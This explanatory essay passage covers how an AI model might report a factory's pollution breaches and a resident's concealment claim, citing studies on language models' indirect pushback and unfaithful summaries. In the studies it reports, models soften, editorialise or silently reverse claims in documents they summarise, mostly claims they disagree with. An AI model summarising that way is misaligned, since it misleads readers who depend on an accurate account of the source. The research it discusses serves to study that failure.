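> I can't tell whether the plant harmed residents, because I found no data on how much of the chemical reached them or whether anyone became ill. The public records I found do show that the plant broke its pollution limit. The permit office lists 24 breaches in 730 daily samples over two years. A resident who is suing the plant says its managers hid the breaches. Her main evidence is that the company's newsletter never mentioned them. However, 21 of the breaches came within three weeks, and in the first of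 those weeks the plant's manager wrote to the town council about the problem.

The opening uses "don't show that it did" instead of "no" because missing health data isn't evidence that everyone is well. "I found" limits the claim to what the model searched. The breaches appear without "alleged" or "reportedly" because the permit office itself marked them as breaches. If the model has seen only the dossier's copy of the records, it should write "permit records reproduced in a resident's dossier" and not invoke the office's authority.

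The 730 samples add information that the author left out, but they don't show how serious the breaches were. One enormous release could do more harm than 24 small ones. If the records give the size of each breach, the answer should mention the largest.

The phrase "a resident who is suing the plant" appears beside the accusation of concealment, where her interest matters, and not beside the permit records. It is more informative than "activist", which some readers will take as praise and others as an insult. "Says" is neutral, whereas "revealed" would endorse the accusation and "claims" would hint that she's wrong. Stating her evidence lets the user see how thin it is. It may also help legally, since American courts often treat a conclusion as protected opinion when the writer sets out the true facts behind it.

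The second paragraph is still riskier. The user didn't ask about concealment, and a small plant may have so few managers that readers could identify them without names. Wikipedia's editors would leave the accusation out under their rule on living people. A model could reasonably stop after the first paragraph and keep the second for a user who asks what the managers knew. The council letter has to stay with the accusation, though, because an answer that included the newsletter without the letter would repeat the author's omission.

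### When caution buries a finding

One objection to the third answer is that people skim. If a model adds many qualifications to a true finding, some users will conclude that the finding is baseless.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) offers some evidence on how people read careful answers. The researchers took false statements from academic test questions and put them into requests for help, such as a student asking for search terms on something a teacher had said. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in five languages. They pushed back in 65.3% of answers, but often indirectly, for instance by calling a false statement an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all answers, they mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

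The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading. Among the English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably corrected people. English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate just 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback, and even after explicit refutation they did so only 46.7% of the time. Among the Chinese speakers, only answers that began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly produced a significant correction. The three groups also differed in education, so language may not explain the difference.

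Length was probably part of the problem. The answers averaged 46.7 lines, and the pushback took up only two or three of them.

The study used settled academic facts and paid participants to read the answers. A user worried about local drinking water might read more closely, or might look only for a yes or no. The study also tested whether people notice that a statement is false, while the concern here is that they'll miss a true one. It still seems likely that readers overlook a vague confirmation as easily as a vague correction. "Some records suggest there may have been compliance concerns" would be a bad way to report 24 official breaches.

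Explicit wording is therefore right for the breaches and for the absence of health data in the dossier, but wrong for the concealment claim, which the evidence leaves open. Making models more combative isn't a good solution either. When the researchers started each answer with "Wait a minute", models pushed back more against false statements, but some also challenged true ones. A model with that habit might dispute the 24 breaches because an activist reported them.

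### Summarising a dossier without vouching for it

A user might upload the dossier and ask only what is in it, not whether the plant poisoned the town. The model should then report the author's case accurately, including the parts that seem doubtful, which it can do without endorsing them. A journalist, a judge or the plant's own lawyer needs to know exactly what she wrote.

Models sometimes change the text instead. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. In one version the claim agreed with what models generally believe, and in the other it contradicted it. They asked 22 versions of models from eight families for summaries, and had another model judge whether each summary reported the claim as written:

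faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeable claims (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable claims (%)

Every model reported claims it agreed with more faithfully than claims it didn't, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully reporting about 99% of the claims it agreed with and 66.7% of those it didn't. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

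The researchers' categories are easy to apply to the river-town dossier. These are invented summaries of its claim that the plant poisoned the town:

| What the model does | Possible summary | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim as written | "The author says the plant poisoned the town." | Yes |
| Reports it and adds a separate note | "The author says the plant poisoned the town. Note: the dossier contains no health data." | Yes |
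| Softens it | "The author raises concerns about possible health effects." | No |
| Inserts a verdict | "The author falsely says the plant poisoned the town." | No |
| Reverses it | "The author found that the plant did not harm the town." | No |

By this standard, even "alleges" can count as softening if the author stated the claim as fact, though a lawyer might prefer it anyway. "The author states as fact that the plant poisoned the town" would satisfy both the standard and the lawyer, because it keeps her certainty and attributes it to her.

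Silent reversal is the most harmful of these errors because the reader has no reason to suspect it. In Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of summaries of conflicting claims on safety topics after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the people or models choosing the preferred answers had often rejected faithful summaries of false claims. When they rebuilt the pairs for a smaller model to prefer faithful summaries, that model's gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

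Models may summarize a dossier about an obscure plant more faithfully. The gap was close to zero on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where models had no confident belief. When simply asked for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time on those subjects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first sometimes made models less faithful. Claude Sonnet's figure fell to 30.7%, largely because it began treating documents as fiction, satire or thought experiments. The researchers didn't test accusations against real companies or people. Such accusations might make a model more cautious than an ordinary political opinion would.

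Softening is probably the greater risk with dossiers. Seven models were given a simple request to summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, and their summaries were unfaithful 37.2% to 45.7% of the time. The unfaithful summaries mostly weakened claims and almost never reversed them. The posts had no true counterparts for comparison, so some of the changes may have been ordinary mistakes. But a dossier is more like these posts than the formal reports in the main experiment.

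Telling a model to be faithful does not work reliably. The researchers' instruction helped most of the 15 models they tested but made five worse. One of those five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction forbade any added opinion, so the model stopped answering this way, and its faithfulness on some social topics fell by 26.3 points. A better instruction would ask for the author's claims at the strength she gave them, followed by any doubts under a separate heading.

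Under the republication rule, a person who neutrally repeats a false accusation can still be liable, even without vouching for it. The court in the Audubon case did distinguish summarising from vouching, and withheld its protection from publishers who endorse or distort the charges. The practical risk also depends on who reads the summary. Someone who uploaded the dossier has already seen the accusation, but someone who typed the plant's name into a search engine may first learn of it from the model. The second user hasn't asked for a summary of the dossier, so the model should answer their question from the best records it can find.
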